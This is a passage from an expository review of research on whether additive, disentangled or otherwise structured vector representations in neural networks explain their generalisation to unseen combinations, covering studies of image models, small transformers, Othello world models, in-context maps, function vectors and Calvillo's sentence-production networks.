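The theorem applies to properties with two values each and to linear readouts trained in the standard way. It concludes that the vectors must be additive, and that the step from one value to the other must be at right angles to the corresponding step for every other property. The proof runs roughly as follows:

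1. Start with a red square and add one item for each property that differs only in that property, here a blue square and a red circle. These three items are a permitted training set, and only one of them is blue.
2. Standard training moves a linear readout towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. On a suitable scale, the items closest to this boundary score +1 on one side and −1 on the other. The only blue item is necessarily the closest blue one, so it scores exactly +1.
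3. By stability, the readout is the same whichever combination the training set starts from. Each combination is the only one of its colour in some permitted set. Every blue item therefore scores exactly +1 and every red item exactly −1, whatever their shapes.
4. The widest gap lies along the shortest line between the two classes. Comparing the set that starts from the red square with the one that starts from the blue square shows that this line must join two items that differ only in colour. The step from red to blue is therefore the same for every shape, which makes the vectors additive.
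5. Changing the shape does not affect the colour score, so the step for shape must be at right angles to the step for colour.

A small example shows why the right angle matters:

| | Rectangle | Slanted parallelogram |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| Blue circle | (2, 1) | (3.5, 1) |

Both arrangements are additive, and in both a straight line can separate the red items from the blue ones. If the readout trains on everything except the red circle, the widest gap in both arrangements is between the red square and the blue square, so the boundary is where the first number equals 1. In the rectangle, the red circle is on the correct side. In the slanted arrangement, its first number is 1.5, so the readout classifies it as blue.

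Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely existing image models approach this ideal, including CLIP and SigLIP, which are trained to match images with captions, and DINO models, which learn from images alone. Across three datasets, additive structure explained a moderate part of the variation in the models' vectors, with an R² between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The directions for different properties were also nearly at right angles to each other. Their average cosine was about 0.1 (0 is a perfect right angle), compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights.

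The paper compares structure with generalisation by training linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and testing them on unseen combinations. Models with more additive vectors had higher accuracy on all three datasets. The relationship held for much smaller and much larger training sets, although it flattened where accuracy was near its maximum. A model with random weights had low additivity and low accuracy, so the result doesn't come merely from the size of the vectors.

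But the models also differ in size and training data, and a generally better model might do better on both measures. Accuracy was often far from perfect, so the models don't meet the theorem's three conditions, and it doesn't strictly apply to them. The correlation therefore supports a looser claim, that more additive structure goes with better generalisation even when neither is perfect.

The word "requires" in the title depends heavily on the stability condition. When they drop this condition, Uselis and colleagues can construct vectors from which a linear readout classifies every combination correctly, even though R² is only 0.32. Some items in such arrangements lie extremely close to a boundary, so slightly different training could change how those items are classified. The theorem describes the requirements for robust generalisation, and a network can pass a particular test without meeting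 them.

The other assumptions also exclude many cases. The network that produces the vectors stays fixed while only the readout trains on different sets, but most networks learn both together. An input's vector must not depend on other inputs, which excludes language models that learn a task from examples in their prompt. Describing an image as a list of properties doesn't record which property belongs to which object, or how the objects are related. Every combination also has to exist, but in Bob and Jilly's world nobody plays soccer inside.

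That last assumption matters for the comparison with situation vectors. If every colour occurs equally often with every shape, colour carries no information about shape, and putting their vectors at right angles correctly reflects this. But situation vectors also have to represent tendencies, such as Charlie's preference for chess, so they may be less additive than the theorem requires. Evidence that additive structure accompanies generalisation therefore does not necessarily show that a match with the world does too.

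### Two domains with the same relations

Hinton's network gave English and Italian relatives similar vectors because their families had the same structure. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, studied a similar arrangement and recorded when the vectors aligned. Their analogy puzzle also shows whether a match between two sets of vectors accompanies generalisation.

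The small world contains 20 items in two domains of ten. Every ordered pair of items in the first domain has a relation, drawn at random from a list of 10,000, and the corresponding pair in the second domain has the same relation. If A is related to B as P is to Q, then P is probably A's counterpart. A small transformer learned three kinds of facts:

- single relations, such as the one that leads from A to B
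- chains of two relations, such as those that lead from A through B to C
- counterparts, which the network has to name when it receives an item and a special symbol, f

Minegishi and colleagues withheld a tenth of the chains and a tenth of the counterparts. The network first memorised the training facts, then answered the withheld chains, and only later named the withheld counterparts. There were only ten counterparts, so each run tested just one, and the exact accuracy figures mean little. But the network also named the withheld counterparts last when the domains had other sizes.

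To measure the match between the domains, Minegishi and colleagues added up the squared distances between the embeddings of counterparts. This total had already fallen substantially when the network began to name new counterparts. The network also came to treat f as a fixed step from one domain to the other:

vector of the counterpart ≈ vector of the item + vector of f

If P is A's counterpart and Q is B's, then P − A and Q − B are both approximately f, and the four vectors form a parallelogram. The network gave the right answer a higher probability when these differences were closer to f, and closeness and probability rose together during training.

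The structure and the ability also failed to develop under many conditions. With only 100 relations to tell the items apart, the network never learned to name new counterparts. Moderate weight decay made this ability appear earlier, but strong weight decay prevented it. The narrowest networks almost never succeeded, medium-width networks succeeded more often, and the widest had more difficulty again. In some runs, the network learned to name new counterparts and later lost the ability. Performance declined when Minegishi and colleagues made the correspondence between the domains imperfect.

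Under strong weight decay, the network could still answer new chains of relations, so combining two relations does not depend on the same conditions as finding counterparts. A match between the domains is directly useful only for finding counterparts, so one kind of structure need not accompany every kind of generalisation.

Minegishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in two versions of Gemma 2, a language model whose weights they kept fixed. They described two small domains in a prompt and asked the model for a missing counterpart. The vectors of counterparts stayed far apart until the later layers, where they moved closer together as the right answer became more probable. This evidence is weaker because many other things change between the early and late layers. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational, even for the small transformer.

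### Compositional codes that may stop at the training data

Additive vectors are one kind of compositional code, meaning a code in which a fixed rule gives the vector of a combination from the vectors of its parts. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measures how far a transformer's vectors depart from such a rule. In an artificial language similar to SCAN, accuracy on unseen combinations was higher when the departures were smaller.

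McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found compositional codes in many kinds of networks. The codes they looked for multiply each part's vector by a vector for its position, then add the products. Phillips proposed a similar multiplication for binding "mango" to "colour". Including position distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", which would have the same vector if the three word vectors were simply added.

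McCoy and colleagues fitted a code of this kind to a network's vectors, replaced the originals with the fitted vectors and let the network continue. If it still gave the right answers, the fitted code contained what the network needed. The method worked for small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. It also worked for the language model GPT-OSS on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar, where accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own.

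They then tested whether these codes combine parts with positions. For example, when fitting the code to the letter networks, they left out every list with C in third place. The fitted code still usually gave good vectors for those lists. This was possible only because the network represented C in third place the same way as other letters there, not with a separate code for that pairing.

The code was fitted without lists that had C in third place, but the network had trained on such lists. The test therefore shows that the network's code is orderly for combinations in the training data, but it can't show what the network would do with a new combination.

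McCoy and colleagues point out that networks often do badly in that situation. In experiments by Kim and Linzen in 2020, networks learned to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was the object. If most networks have compositional codes, this failure needs an explanation.

Networks may develop such codes only for the combinations they have encountered. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, which stores a separate vector for every word. Training might arrange "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" in a parallelogram. But if the training text had not contained "queen", its vector would have stayed at its random starting point instead of moving to the fourth corner. The parallelograms that word2vec forms among words in its training text would not help it represent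 a missing word.

The argument shows that a compositional code does not guarantee generalisation, but not how often networks with such a code fail to generalise. Word2vec is a simple table, whereas most networks compute a sentence's vector from the vectors for its words. McCoy and colleagues did not measure the codes of the networks that failed on "hedgehog", so those codes may not have been compositional. Such failures aren't inevitable, since the standard transformer in Lake and Baroni's experiments handled most words in new roles.

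### Factors kept apart

Image models offer more direct evidence against a simple connection. Researchers had hoped that networks would generalise if trained to separate the factors that vary in a set of images, such as an object's colour, shape and position. In a perfectly separated (or "disentangled") code, changing one factor changes only its own part of the vector. A network with such a code should be able to combine a familiar colour with a familiar shape even if it has never seen them together.

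Montero and colleagues tested this in 2021 with variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct the image from it. In *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022), Xu and colleagues instead trained simple readouts on the vectors and tested them on new combinations of factors. According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), both studies found that networks that separated the factors better did not generalise better, and sometimes generalised worse. Both studies used codes that represent each factor with a single number, so the result might not extend to codes that use several numbers for each factor.

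By contrast, Abbasi and colleagues found in 2024 that CLIP models with better-separated vectors recognised unusual combinations of objects and attributes more accurately (cited by Uselis and colleagues). This difference suggests that the link between structure and generalisation depends on what the network has to do with its vectors.

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025), Liang and colleagues found that even when an image-generating network started from perfectly separated factors, its later layers usually mixed them again. When given a combination it hadn't seen in training, the network superimposed images it had memorised. For example, suppose a network learns to draw a spot at a given height and distance from the left, but its training never includes the top right corner. If asked for a spot there, it might draw a blend of spots from the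 top left and the bottom right.

A vector with one number for height and one for distance has exactly the additive, right-angled structure that Uselis and colleagues describe. In their setting, a linear readout would generalise from it. But drawing a spot takes several nonlinear layers, which need not keep height and distance separate. Vegner and colleagues warn of this kind of failure.

Separated factors can also fail with a linear readout, if the answer depends on how the factors combine. Suppose a network's vectors are the sum of one vector for Bob's location and one for Jilly's, and that it has to say whether the two are in the same place. A score of 1 means yes and −1 means no:

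| | Jilly inside | Jilly outside |
|---|---|---|
| Bob inside | 1 | −1 |
| Bob outside | −1 | not in training |

By the same arithmetic as for the green circle, the readout's score for the missing case has to be −1 − 1 − 1, or −3. When Bob and Jilly are both outside, the network therefore classifies them as being in different places, and by a wide margin. Its perfect additive structure leads to this wrong answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), cited by Uselis and colleagues, work out which tasks linear readouts can solve when the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. Such readouts can only add up a value for each part, or for each group of parts that occurred together in training.

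*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes similar failures in images, which Montero and colleagues reported in 2024. Their models separated the factors well but did not generalise when the factors interacted. Rotation and shape interact, for example, because a quarter turn changes the appearance of a heart but not of a square. The 2026 paper calls the relationship between separated factors and generalisation unclear, and focuses on interacting factors because existing methods are known to perform poorly on them.

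## Whether altering the structure alters generalisation

Researchers can test whether a network relies on the structure of its vectors by giving it different vectors to learn from, training it towards a particular arrangement of vectors, or editing its vectors while it runs.

### Scrambled situation vectors

The natural test of Frank and colleagues' argument is to scramble the situation vectors. If a network generalises because its vectors copy the world, it should generalise worse when they don't. But situation vectors contain two kinds of structure. One is the correlations between events, such as the overlap between soccer and "outside". The other is a fixed rule that the vector for "A and B" is found by multiplying the vectors for A and B number by number. That rule would work just as well for vectors unrelated to any world.

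If an experimenter gives every situation its own random vector, the vector for "hide-and-seek outside" is unrelated to those for "hide-and-seek" and "outside". No learner could then work out the right vector for this combination if training left it out, so a network's failure to do so would not show that generalisation depends on the correlations.

A more informative control scrambles only the basic events and keeps the rule. One way to do this is to shuffle the numbers within each event's vector, using a different shuffle for each event:

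| | Original | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| soccer | 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 |
| outside | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| soccer and outside | 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| belief in "outside" given soccer | 1 | 1/3 |

Each event is as common as before, but soccer no longer implies being outside. Over many shuffles, the belief in "outside" given soccer would average 0.5, the same as its prior. The vector for the combination is still the product of the other two vectors, so a network that has learned both events and the rule can still produce it.

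If a network trained on shuffled vectors did as well on "hide-and-seek outside" as one trained on the originals, it would not need the correlations. Its success would have to come from the rule and from the regular way each word contributes to a sentence. If it did worse, the correlations would probably be helping the network trained on the originals. The experimenter would first have to check that both networks had learned their training sentences equally well, because vectors without common patterns may be harder to learn.

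Neither control suits every test. For the 88 sentences about winning in the 2006 experiment, even completely random vectors would be informative. "Jilly beats Bob at soccer" describes the same situation as "Jilly wins at soccer", which training allowed, so a network could succeed by learning that the two phrases are interchangeable. But for the basic events of the 2009 world, even the milder control, shuffling, removes too much structure. "Charlie plays with the doll" has its own row in the truth table, and after a shuffle nothing about that row follows from any other. The experimenter would instead have to change the world, for example by dropping the rule that each toy belongs in specific places, and compute new vectors from it.

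No published study is known to have run either control on situation vectors. Frank and Haselager varied the network's size and the strength of its reservoir connections, but not the vectors it had to learn. Brasoveanu and Dotlacil changed the targets by adding entity vectors, and scores on basic events improved in most architectures. This is the best evidence from this small world that altering the structure of the targets alters generalisation. But their 2025 design compares only targets with and without entity vectors. A third condition, in which the 150 additional numbers came from another, randomly chosen situation, would show whether the networks benefit from the information about Charlie or just from having more to learn.

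The closest equivalent for vectors that a network learns itself is Noroozizadeh and colleagues' experiment with frozen embeddings, in which networks failed to find paths. This suggests that path-finding relied on how the embeddings were arranged, although freezing them also leaves a network with fewer weights to adjust.

### Training vectors into shape

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) trained language models directly on the arrangement of their vectors. In their task, a model receives one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "zir", and has to answer "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials, without warning, the correct answers for all four words reverse. A model that treats the words separately will get each of them wrong before relearning it, while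 one that has learned the structure needs only one error to update all four answers. If the answer for "baf" has reversed, so has the answer for "zir".

Zeng and Wang call the two sets of correct answers contexts. They tested 11 Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, in 30 sessions each. A session counted as showing inference if the model did significantly better than chance on the next new word after the one that revealed the reversal. In a session with 12 reversals, that requires at least ten correct answers, which a model guessing at random would get about 2% of the time.

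In sessions with inference, the step from one context's vector to the other's was closer to parallel across words than in sessions without it. A decoder trained to tell the contexts apart on some words also worked better on the others (85.0% against 75.4%). The vectors distinguished the words almost perfectly in both kinds of session, so the difference was in how the models represented the context.

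To test whether this order helped, Zeng and Wang gave the models additional training that scored only the arrangement of their vectors, not their predictions. They grouped a model's vectors by context, correct response and reward, and averaged each group. For each combination of response and reward, they then calculated the step from one context's average to the other's, and penalised any difference in direction between these steps. For example, the penalty is 1 for the steps (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are at right angles, and 0 for (2, 0) and (1, 0), which differ only in length. They did the same for steps between responses and steps between rewards.

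For comparison, Zeng and Wang also trained the original models in the ordinary way, to predict the responses and outcomes in sequences from the task:

| | Original models | Trained only on the arrangement | Trained to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with inference | 16.2% | 43.2% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy on the next new word | 45% | 63% | 77% |

The effect depended on which layers received the geometric training. Training the lowest third of the layers raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, which was not significant. Training the middle third raised it by 17 points, and the highest third by 21. In the original models, the difference between sessions with and without inference was also clearest in the highest layers. This pattern makes it less likely that the improvement was a general effect of more training.

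The main difficulty is that the procedure used labels for the true context, which the model is supposed to work out, and the correct response, which it is supposed to give. To make the steps parallel, a model has to encode both just before it answers. It may therefore have learned the task from the labels, and the parallel steps may have added nothing. A fair comparison would use the same labels to reward a different property, such as vectors from which a flexible decoder can recover the context. Another would shuffle the labels. Comparing the trained models with the original ones, which had no additional training, cannot separate these explanations.

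Parallel steps also can't be all that matters for generalisation. Geometric training of the highest layers raised their parallelism score to about 0.87, where 1 means exactly parallel. Ordinary training raised the score only to 0.64, averaged over all layers, but produced inference in far more sessions. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different layers.

The task is also easier than a test on unseen combinations. A session alternates between the same two contexts 10 to 16 times, so after the first two blocks the model's prompt will usually contain every word in both contexts. The task measures whether the model applies evidence about one word to another, which is a useful kind of generalisation but not the kind Frank and Phillips disagree about.

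Another approach is to build the structure into the network. Dats (2026), in *On the Geometry of Analogical Reasoning in Latent Space*, did this for ARC, a collection of visual puzzles that require inferring a transformation from a few examples. The network computes the difference between the vectors for each example's input and output, averages these differences, and adds the average to the vector for the new input. If two examples give the differences (2, 1) and (2, 1.2), it adds (2, 1.1). This network generalised better than networks that compared the examples by attention, the mechanism transformers use to compare and mix vectors. Like Liu and colleagues' addition network, it relies on the structure by design, so the result shows that such a structure can be useful, but not that ordinary networks use it.

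### Editing the board in Othello

The best-known edit of a small world inside a network involves the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

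Li and colleagues trained decoders that could recover the state of each square from the network's internal vectors. They then adjusted those vectors in the middle of a game until the decoder classified a particular disc as the opposite colour, and let the network continue. If the network used this information, it should predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Judged against that board, its predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

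Some of the altered boards could not occur in any legal game. The edit reduced the average number of errors on these boards from 2.59 to 0.06. A network that had only memorised which moves tend to follow others would have had no basis for predicting moves on them.

The original decoders needed an intermediate layer, so they may have computed part of the board state themselves instead of reading it all from the network's vectors. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear decoder is enough if it distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. They could then change a disc on the represented board by adding a direction to the vector, and the predicted moves changed accordingly.

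*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) tested whether networks treat two lists of moves alike when both lead to the same board. An Othello network trained on randomly generated games largely passed, but one trained on championship games did not, although both nearly always predicted legal moves. Whether a network represents a world coherently therefore depends on its training data, even in a game with fixed rules.

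These edits show that the network uses its square-by-square record of the board. They are stronger evidence of reliance than any available for situation vectors, because changing a specific fact produces the specific answers that follow from it. But they do not show that similarity between the vectors for different boards helps the network to generalise.

### Maps made from a prompt

A language model can also form an orderly arrangement while reading a prompt, without any change to its weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk across the grid, one square at a time, and gave a language model the list of words they passed through. The model had to continue the list with a word from a neighbouring square.

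When the list was short, the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B reflected the words' ordinary meanings. As the list grew, they rearranged into something like the grid. On a ring of words, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, but in a later layer they were on opposite sides, where the experimenters had put them. The old arrangement sometimes remained alongside the new one. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two directions with the most variation still showed the normal order of the week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

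The measure of the rearrangement was the sum of the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words. This sum reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Simply copying word pairs seen earlier in the list could not explain how the accuracy rose.

Park and colleagues then tried to move a word to another place on the map. They took the vector of the last word in the list and replaced its coordinates along the two or three main directions with those of a different word. If the model used these coordinates, it should now predict a neighbour of that other word. The table shows how often its most probable prediction was such a neighbour, over 1,000 lists for each shape and every possible destination:

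| | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coordinates changed | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| Three coordinates changed | 77% | 68% | 42% |
| Nothing changed | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector used instead | 17% | 16% | 6% |

The coordinates clearly affect the predictions, but Park and colleagues present the experiment as preliminary and not as a full explanation of them. The experiment also leaves open how the model uses the coordinates. Two or three numbers are enough to identify each word on a small map, so changing them might only cause the later layers to treat "bird" as the last word and retrieve what had followed it earlier in the list. An arbitrary code would work equally well for this. An experimenter could test whether distance on the map matters by moving a word to a point between two others and checking whether the model predicts the neighbours of both.

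In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such maps for anything else. They call a representation inert in a given situation if it is present but does not affect the model's response. They used three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model, with words arranged on grids and along lines.

One experiment changed only the point at which the model had to use the map. The list appeared either as the start of the model's own reply, so the model could continue it at once, or in the user's message, so a few formatting markers separated it from the answer. The models reliably chose a valid next word in the first case but struggled in the second, even with longer lists. The maps were about equally accurate in both conditions, and if anything slightly better when the list was in the user's message.

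Lepori and colleagues also designed a harder task. After the walk, the prompt gave several examples of a rule, such as going from each word to the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was about 40% on the four-by-four grid and lower on most other maps with rules of two or more steps.

Even 40% is not far above what a model could achieve by guessing. For a rule of one step, a model that named a random neighbour from the walk would be right a third of the time. For a rule of two steps down, this grid has only eight possible pairs, and no word occurs in two of them. Six examples and the question leave only three words unused, so a model could also reach 33% by choosing one of them at random.

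When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid. Learning the rule was therefore not the models' main difficulty. When the same words appeared again in the examples of the rule, their vectors reflected the grid less accurately than they had during the walk, so the maps seem to have been unavailable when the models needed them.

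GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better on words arranged along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models made almost no mistakes when they were given the coordinates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Lepori and colleagues did not edit any vectors, so their evidence that the maps are inert is indirect. It does not contradict the results of Park and colleagues' edits, which tested the immediate continuation of the list. A model can rely on its map to choose the next word but fail to use it a few words later, so evidence that a model relies on a structure for one task does not show that it does so for others.

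### Concept vectors and function vectors

If similarity between vectors drives generalisation, the parts of a network where similar things have similar vectors should also determine its answers. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* for seven relations between words, including opposites, synonyms and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation, such as "hot" with "cold", and then a new word. The prompts were open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, or multiple choice.

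The researchers studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one word's position to another's. They searched for the heads that drive the answers by spoiling the examples in a prompt, for instance by pairing "house" with "cold". They then replaced one head's output with its average on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They used representational similarity analysis to search for heads that represent a relation regardless of format, meaning heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation.

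The two methods identified mostly different heads. Their top-ten lists shared one head in the smallest Llama model and none in the other three models. Their top-100 lists shared between 6 and 39. The heads lay at similar depths, so the methods had not just identified different stages of processing. The result also held when Opiełka and colleagues took the replacement outputs from prompts in a different format.

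A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads that drive the answers, and a concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads chosen for similarity. Function vectors depended heavily on prompt format. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though they still varied somewhat with format.

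Opiełka and colleagues then added these vectors to a model as it processed an ambiguous prompt, which mixed examples of opposites with examples of French translation. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B would normally begin the French translation. The table shows which continuation gained most when they added a vector for opposites, and by how many percentage points:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
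|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", 56 | "sweet", 49 |
| French, open-ended | "su", as in "sucré", 31 | "sweet", 54 |
| English, multiple choice | an opening bracket, 53 | "sweet", 35 |

This example overstates the strength of the concept vectors, which generally had smaller effects than function vectors from a matching format. But the concept vectors' effects were more consistent across formats. A function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards a French opposite, and one from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards the punctuation of a multiple-choice answer.

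The results suggest that the most orderly part of a network need not be the part that produces its answers. The orderly part may still be useful. Adding a concept vector changes the output, so the later layers can evidently use it. It is unclear how much they do so in ordinary operation, when the vector's signal is weaker and the heads that produce the function vectors are also active.

### How an edit can mislead

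An edit can make a network respond to something it normally ignores. Consider again the network that stores the place as 3 or −3 and the winner as 1 or −1, and names Jilly if the output is positive. Suppose that it also has a unit that stays silent as long as the number for the place is 5 or less, and subtracts any excess from the output:

output = winner − max(0, place − 5)

In ordinary operation, the place never exceeds 5, so it has no effect on the answer. Suppose that Jilly has won inside, and a researcher wants to move the players outside. Adding 6 changes the place from −3 to 3, and the network still names Jilly. But if the researcher adds 12 to make sure, the place becomes 9, the output is 1 − 4, or −3, and the network names Bob. The researcher might conclude that the network ordinarily uses the place to determine who won, but the place affected the answer only because the edit raised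 it above its normal range.

Large edits are unreliable evidence of how a model ordinarily uses its vectors. Opiełka and colleagues tried several strengths for their vectors and reported the best for each model. This is a reasonable way to test whether a vector can steer a model, but the best strength may never occur naturally. Replacing a vector with one from a real input avoids extreme values, but it can still combine parts that never occur together.

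Edits can also miss structure that the network relies on. Suppose the network stores the winner in two units, both 1 or both −1, and answers according to the sign of their sum. Setting either unit to zero leaves the sign unchanged. A researcher who tested the units separately would see no effect, although the network could not name the winner if both were set to zero.

A general loss of accuracy after an edit is weak evidence that generalisation depends on the edited structure, because almost any damage can cause it. The evidence is stronger if the edit produces a particular answer that the researcher predicted in advance, and a random change of the same size does not. The Othello edits are persuasive for this reason, even on impossible boards. The network had never encountered those boards, but it still predicted the moves that the rules would allow, which would be very unlikely if the edit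 had merely disrupted it.

Natural edits are especially difficult in small worlds because so many events depend on one another. Changing "outside" to "inside" in a vector for a soccer match leaves the rest of the vector describing soccer, which nobody in Bob and Jilly's world plays indoors. If the network then gives a strange answer, it may be relying on the place, or the edited vector may not match any situation in its world.

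## Combinations that the small world rules out

An edited vector that matches no situation in the small world can also be used to test whether a network combines parts by rule. People can describe things that never happen. In the small world of 2009, people play chess only in the bedroom, but anyone who understands "Charlie plays chess in the bedroom" also understands "Charlie plays chess in the playground". A network that combines parts by rule should manage both sentences, while one that relies on the regularities of its world should have trouble with the second, because everything it has learned about chess places the game in the bedroom.

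Calvillo and colleagues ran this test in 2021, after a series of easier ones. Their network, unlike Frank and colleagues', turns situations into sentences.

### Forty-four probabilities

The 150-number situation vectors were a poor input for this task, because compression had erased the difference between playing well and badly, and between winning with ease and with difficulty. Calvillo and colleagues therefore introduced belief vectors, which contain the probability of each of the 44 basic events given the situation. They compute a belief vector by averaging all the observations, out of 25,000, in which the situation is true. In the eight observations from the world with chess, "outside" is true four times. Three of those four include soccer and none includes chess, so the belief vector for "outside" is 0.75 for soccer, 1 for outside and 0 for chess.

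Calvillo (2019), in *Connectionist Language Production*, gives the full vector for "Charlie plays chess". In that vector, "Charlie is in the bedroom" has the value 1, and every other location for Charlie has the value 0. Chess takes two players, so "Heidi plays chess" has the value 0.51 and "Sophia plays chess" has the value 0.49.

The network is a simple recurrent network with 120 intermediate units. At each step, it receives the belief vector, its previous state, the word it has just produced, and a number that specifies whether the sentence is active or passive. It then outputs the word with the highest activation.

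Calvillo and colleagues discarded all sentences that describe impossible situations. Of the remaining 782 situations, 424 have both active and passive sentences. The other 358 have only active ones, because the grammar has no passive for sentences like "Heidi beats Charlie" or "Charlie plays".

### New situations and missing passives

They trained ten networks with each kind of vector, withholding different items each time. The table shows how often the network's sentence exactly matched a correct one:

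| What the network had to produce | Belief vectors | Situation vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, when training had included the active | 92.9% | 70.0% |
| Active, when training had included the passive | 92.1% | 69.3% |
| Active, for a new situation | 90.0% | 65.7% |
| Passive, for a new situation | 90.7% | 70.0% |
| Active, for a new situation that has no passive | 87.1% | 37.1% |

Calvillo and colleagues used only belief vectors in the 2016 version of the experiment, and the average was 88.6%. Most errors in both versions were small, such as "a girl plays with a doll inside" when the input specified Heidi.

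These results are good, but the test was fairly easy. Only 28 situations were entirely new to each network. It had trained on the other 754, many of which differed from the new ones in a single detail. Because the experimenters withheld situations at random, Hadley's objection to random samples applies here too.

In a harder test, the network had to produce passives that the grammar lacks. It could go beyond the patterns of its language, but not reliably. For "Sophia beats Charlie with ease", it produced "a game is won with ease by Sophia", which is a sensible solution. Calvillo and colleagues also let the network produce several sentences per situation, by following every word whose activation exceeded 0.12. In 39 of the 84 situations they examined, some of these sentences confused winning with losing, and in 12 the network produced sentences like "Sophia is won with difficulty by Charlie".

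### Old words in new places

The next tests withheld the name of a game from one position. For example, training included "someone plays soccer" and "someone wins at chess", but never "someone plays chess". The table shows how often the network produced a correct sentence containing the missing phrase, in situations where that phrase would have been appropriate:

| Missing phrase | Chess | Hide-and-seek | Soccer |
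|---|---|---|---|
| "plays …" | 85.0% | 39.4% | 4.3% |
| "loses at …" | 91.3% | 19.9% | 92.7% |
| "… is played" | 99.3% | 97.2% | 85.0% |

Calvillo and colleagues explain the wide spread mainly by whether the speaker has to name the game. Soccer is the only game that people play in the street, so "Charlie plays a game in the street" already identifies it. People play both chess and hide-and-seek in the bedroom, so a speaker must name the game there. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the network described the situation wrongly, since it may have used other words. The figures for "hide-and-seek" after "plays" support this explanation. The network used the phrase in 63.3% of the situations where it was necessary and in 4.1% of those where naming the place was enough.

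But the explanation is incomplete, because "Charlie loses in the street" also identifies soccer, and yet the network produced "loses at soccer" 92.7% of the time. One possible reason is that many kinds of words can follow "plays", including "a game", "well" and "in", while only a game can follow "loses at", so the name of the game has fewer competitors. Calvillo and colleagues themselves suspect the output layer, in which a word can gain activation only if others lose it.

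The network scored badly on hide-and-seek after "loses at" for a different reason. In that game, the loser can be in the bedroom while the winner is in the bathroom. "Heidi beats Sophia in the bedroom" places Heidi in the bedroom, while "Sophia loses in the bedroom" places Sophia there. The vectors for these two sentences are almost the same, and the network often confused them.

### Chess in the playground

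No observation contains chess in the playground, so there is nothing to average and the combination has no belief vector. Its situation vector would be all zeros, as would that of every other impossible event. Calvillo and colleagues therefore altered belief vectors by hand. They took the vector for a person playing a game, set the numbers for all places except the forbidden one to 0, and set the number for that person in the forbidden place to 1. Applied to Calvillo's vector for "Charlie plays chess", the procedure gives:

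| Event | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie plays chess | 1 | 1 |
| Heidi plays chess | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Charlie is in the bedroom | 1 | 0 |
| Charlie is in the playground | 0 | 1 |
| Heidi is in the bedroom | 0.69 | 0 |
| Heidi is in the playground | 0.15 | 0.15 |

They trained three networks on the full set of possible sentences and examined the output by hand. The networks never produced an impossible sentence. They usually named the ordinary place for chess, the bedroom, and for soccer, the street. For hide-and-seek, whose only forbidden place is the street, they left the place out.

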